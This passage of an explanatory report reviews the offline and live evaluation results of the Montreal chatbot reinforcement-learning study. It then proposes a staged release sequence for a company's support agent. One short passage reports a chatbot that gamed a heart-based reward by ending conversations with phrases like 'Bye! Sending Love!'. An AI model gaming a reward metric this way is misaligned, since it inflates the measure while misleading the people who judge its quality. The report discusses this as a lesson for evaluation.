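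They trained one policy with off-policy REINFORCE, using this fixed reward model's prediction as the reward for each turn. They trained another on the raw user scores, giving each turn an equal share of the conversation's final score. For both policies, a response received zero reward if the user's next message was negative.

The product of the weights over a conversation varied too much to be useful, so they truncated it, which in their paper means keeping only the current turn's ratio rather than capping the weight. To limit overfitting to a few thousand dialogues, they started from the policy trained on crowd ratings and updated only one layer of its network.

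#### Estimated and live scores

The researchers estimated each policy's user score by multiplying the reward at each turn of recorded conversations by a truncated weight and adding up the results. They estimated the number of turns the same way, with every reward set to 1. The table compares these estimates with the results of the first live test, in which about 200 people rated each policy. The "score per turn" column, which is not in the paper, is the estimated score divided by the estimated number of turns.

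| Policy | Estimated score | Estimated turns | Score per turn | Live score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd ratings only | 2.06 | 8.19 | 0.252 | 2.80 ± 0.21 |
| Imitating the reward model's scores | 0.94 | 3.66 | 0.257 | 2.74 ± 0.21 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE, raw user scores | 2.45 | 10.08 | 0.243 | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
| Off-policy REINFORCE, learned reward | 1.29 | 5.02 | 0.257 | 2.84 ± 0.23 |
| Q-learning in a simulator | 2.08 | 8.28 | 0.251 | 3.15 ± 0.20 |

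According to the estimates, REINFORCE with raw scores should have earned nearly twice the score of REINFORCE with the learned reward, but live users rated them almost equally. The estimated score per turn explains the difference. The estimated number of turns is the sum of the weights, so dividing the estimated score by it gives a normalised estimate. This is 0.243 with raw scores and slightly higher, 0.257, with the learned reward. The large gap between the estimated scores therefore came from the total weight, not from the quality of each turn.

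The total weight is also a poor guide to how long people would talk. A truncated weight corrects only the current response, so it should average 1 at each recorded turn whatever the new policy is. With accurate probabilities and enough data, the estimated number of turns should have been about the same for all five policies. The estimates ranged from 3.66 to 10.08, which suggests that a few large weights, inaccurate probabilities or the missing unrated conversations distorted them. In the live test, conversations with the two REINFORCE policies averaged 38 and 35 messages, counting both sides.

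Serban and colleagues urged caution about the estimate of 2.45, because truncation biases the estimate and this policy had been trained to maximise the same biased quantity. In addition, the live REINFORCE policies always chose the top candidate, whereas the estimates were for versions that sampled candidates in proportion to their probabilities.

Normalising removes the misleading gap but wouldn't have helped the researchers choose a policy, because all five per-turn scores are within 6% of each other. The live test can't show whether the learned reward helped, because the two REINFORCE policies differ by 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3. A simple set of rules for choosing candidates also scored 2.86.

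#### Two more live tests

The Q-learning policy's 3.15 was significantly higher than every other score in the first test. This policy had practised in a simple simulator that predicted the type of message a user would send next. The researchers then compared it with raw-score REINFORCE in two further tests:

| Live test | Q-learning | REINFORCE, raw user scores |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.86 ± 0.21 |
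| Second | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.12 |
| Third | 3.06 ± 0.17 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |

Neither of the later differences was significant. An average of the three differences, weighted by precision, puts REINFORCE ahead by 0.01 points, with a margin of error of 0.13. This average is not in the paper, but it suggests that the Q-learning policy's early lead was at least partly luck, since the best of six policies in one test often looks better than it is.

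The users may also have changed between tests. The first test took place during the summer holidays, when more children were probably using the chatbot, and by the later tests many users had tried other teams' chatbots. The researchers assigned users to policies at random and ran the policies at the same time, so these changes couldn't favour one policy within a test. They also discarded scores from returning users.

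### A release sequence

The broadband company can run its tests in order of increasing risk to customers. An agent that fails one test should go back for more training before it takes the next.

#### Judges that played no part in training

The company should first have the old and new agents answer the same recorded histories and score the answers with models that played no part in training. Results from Han and colleagues support using such independent models. They used the model that predicts hearts to score ten chatbot versions' answers to 10,000 fixed prompts. None of the versions had trained directly on that model's scores, and their average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests.

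A chatbot then trained on those scores received 28% more hearts in a live test, but it also learned to end conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The scores had correctly predicted the increase, but hearts had become a worse measure of quality.

A single independent judge may be biased, so Mukherjee and colleagues, whose main scores came from GPT-4o, repeated their evaluation with Claude 4 Opus. Evaluators who judge only single answers also miss problems that develop over a conversation.

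#### Estimates from the records

Next, the company should estimate the new agent's success rate from recent chats with its latest chatbot, provided it saved the probabilities that chatbot assigned to its replies. It should report the normalised estimate with the effective sample size and the average weight, overall and for important groups of customers. If 5,000 chats have an effective sample size of 20, the company should treat the estimate as missing.

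The company can check the estimator on its retired chatbots by using one chatbot's records to predict another's known success rate. This shows whether the method works on its customers, but not whether it works for an agent that behaves unlike any of the retired ones.

#### Simulated users

Simulated users can reveal faults that appear only over several turns, such as asking for the same information twice. They are less useful for predicting success rates. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online shopping tasks. Switching the language model that played the user changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulations underestimated agents' success rates on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers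 of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports that simulated users are too cooperative and show little realistic frustration, so agents succeed more often with them than with real people. The company should therefore run both agents with several simulators and treat a consistent drop as a reason to stop, but a consistent improvement as weaker evidence. Wei and colleagues lacked a simulator they considered faithful enough, so they measured their medical agent against recorded conversations.

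#### Human raters

Human raters should hold whole conversations with the old and new agents without knowing which is which. They can also check facts that a customer can't check during the chat, such as whether the agent really booked an engineer. But the raters don't have a broken connection at home, so they may be more patient than customers.

Ratings of single responses are not a good substitute for ratings from live users. In the Montreal project, crowd workers gave the learned policies about 2.6 out of 5 and a rule-based policy 2.25, a difference well outside the margin of error. But live users rated the rule-based policy 2.86, as high as most of the learned ones. The researchers noticed that crowd workers often overrated generic replies, which are acceptable once but tiresome when repeated.

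The ratings couldn't separate the learned policies from each other. *The Bottleneck Simulator* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018), a later paper on the same chatbot, reports the same crowd score of 2.63 for all the policies that started from the crowd-trained network. Their scores were identical because they shared the part of the network that the researchers used to choose responses in that test.

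#### A small randomised live test

Finally, the company should assign a small share of customers at random to the new agent and compare them with customers who use the old one during the same period. It should randomize by customer rather than by chat, so that returning customers keep the same agent.

The main outcome should be something the company can record for every customer, such as whether they contact support again about the same fault within a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 80% to 82%, the company needs about 6,000 customers in each group. If it relied on thumbs-up ratings, which one customer in fifty leaves, it would need about 300,000 in each group to collect as many results. Even then, the missing ratings could bias the comparison, as they could have in the Montreal tests.

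A small test can miss rare harm, seasonal faults and harm to small groups. If none of 6,000 chats contains a false promise, the true rate could still be as high as one in 2,000, or 1,000 false promises in two million chats. The company should therefore set limits on complaints and repeat contacts in advance, expand the release in stages, and keep the old agent ready to take over.
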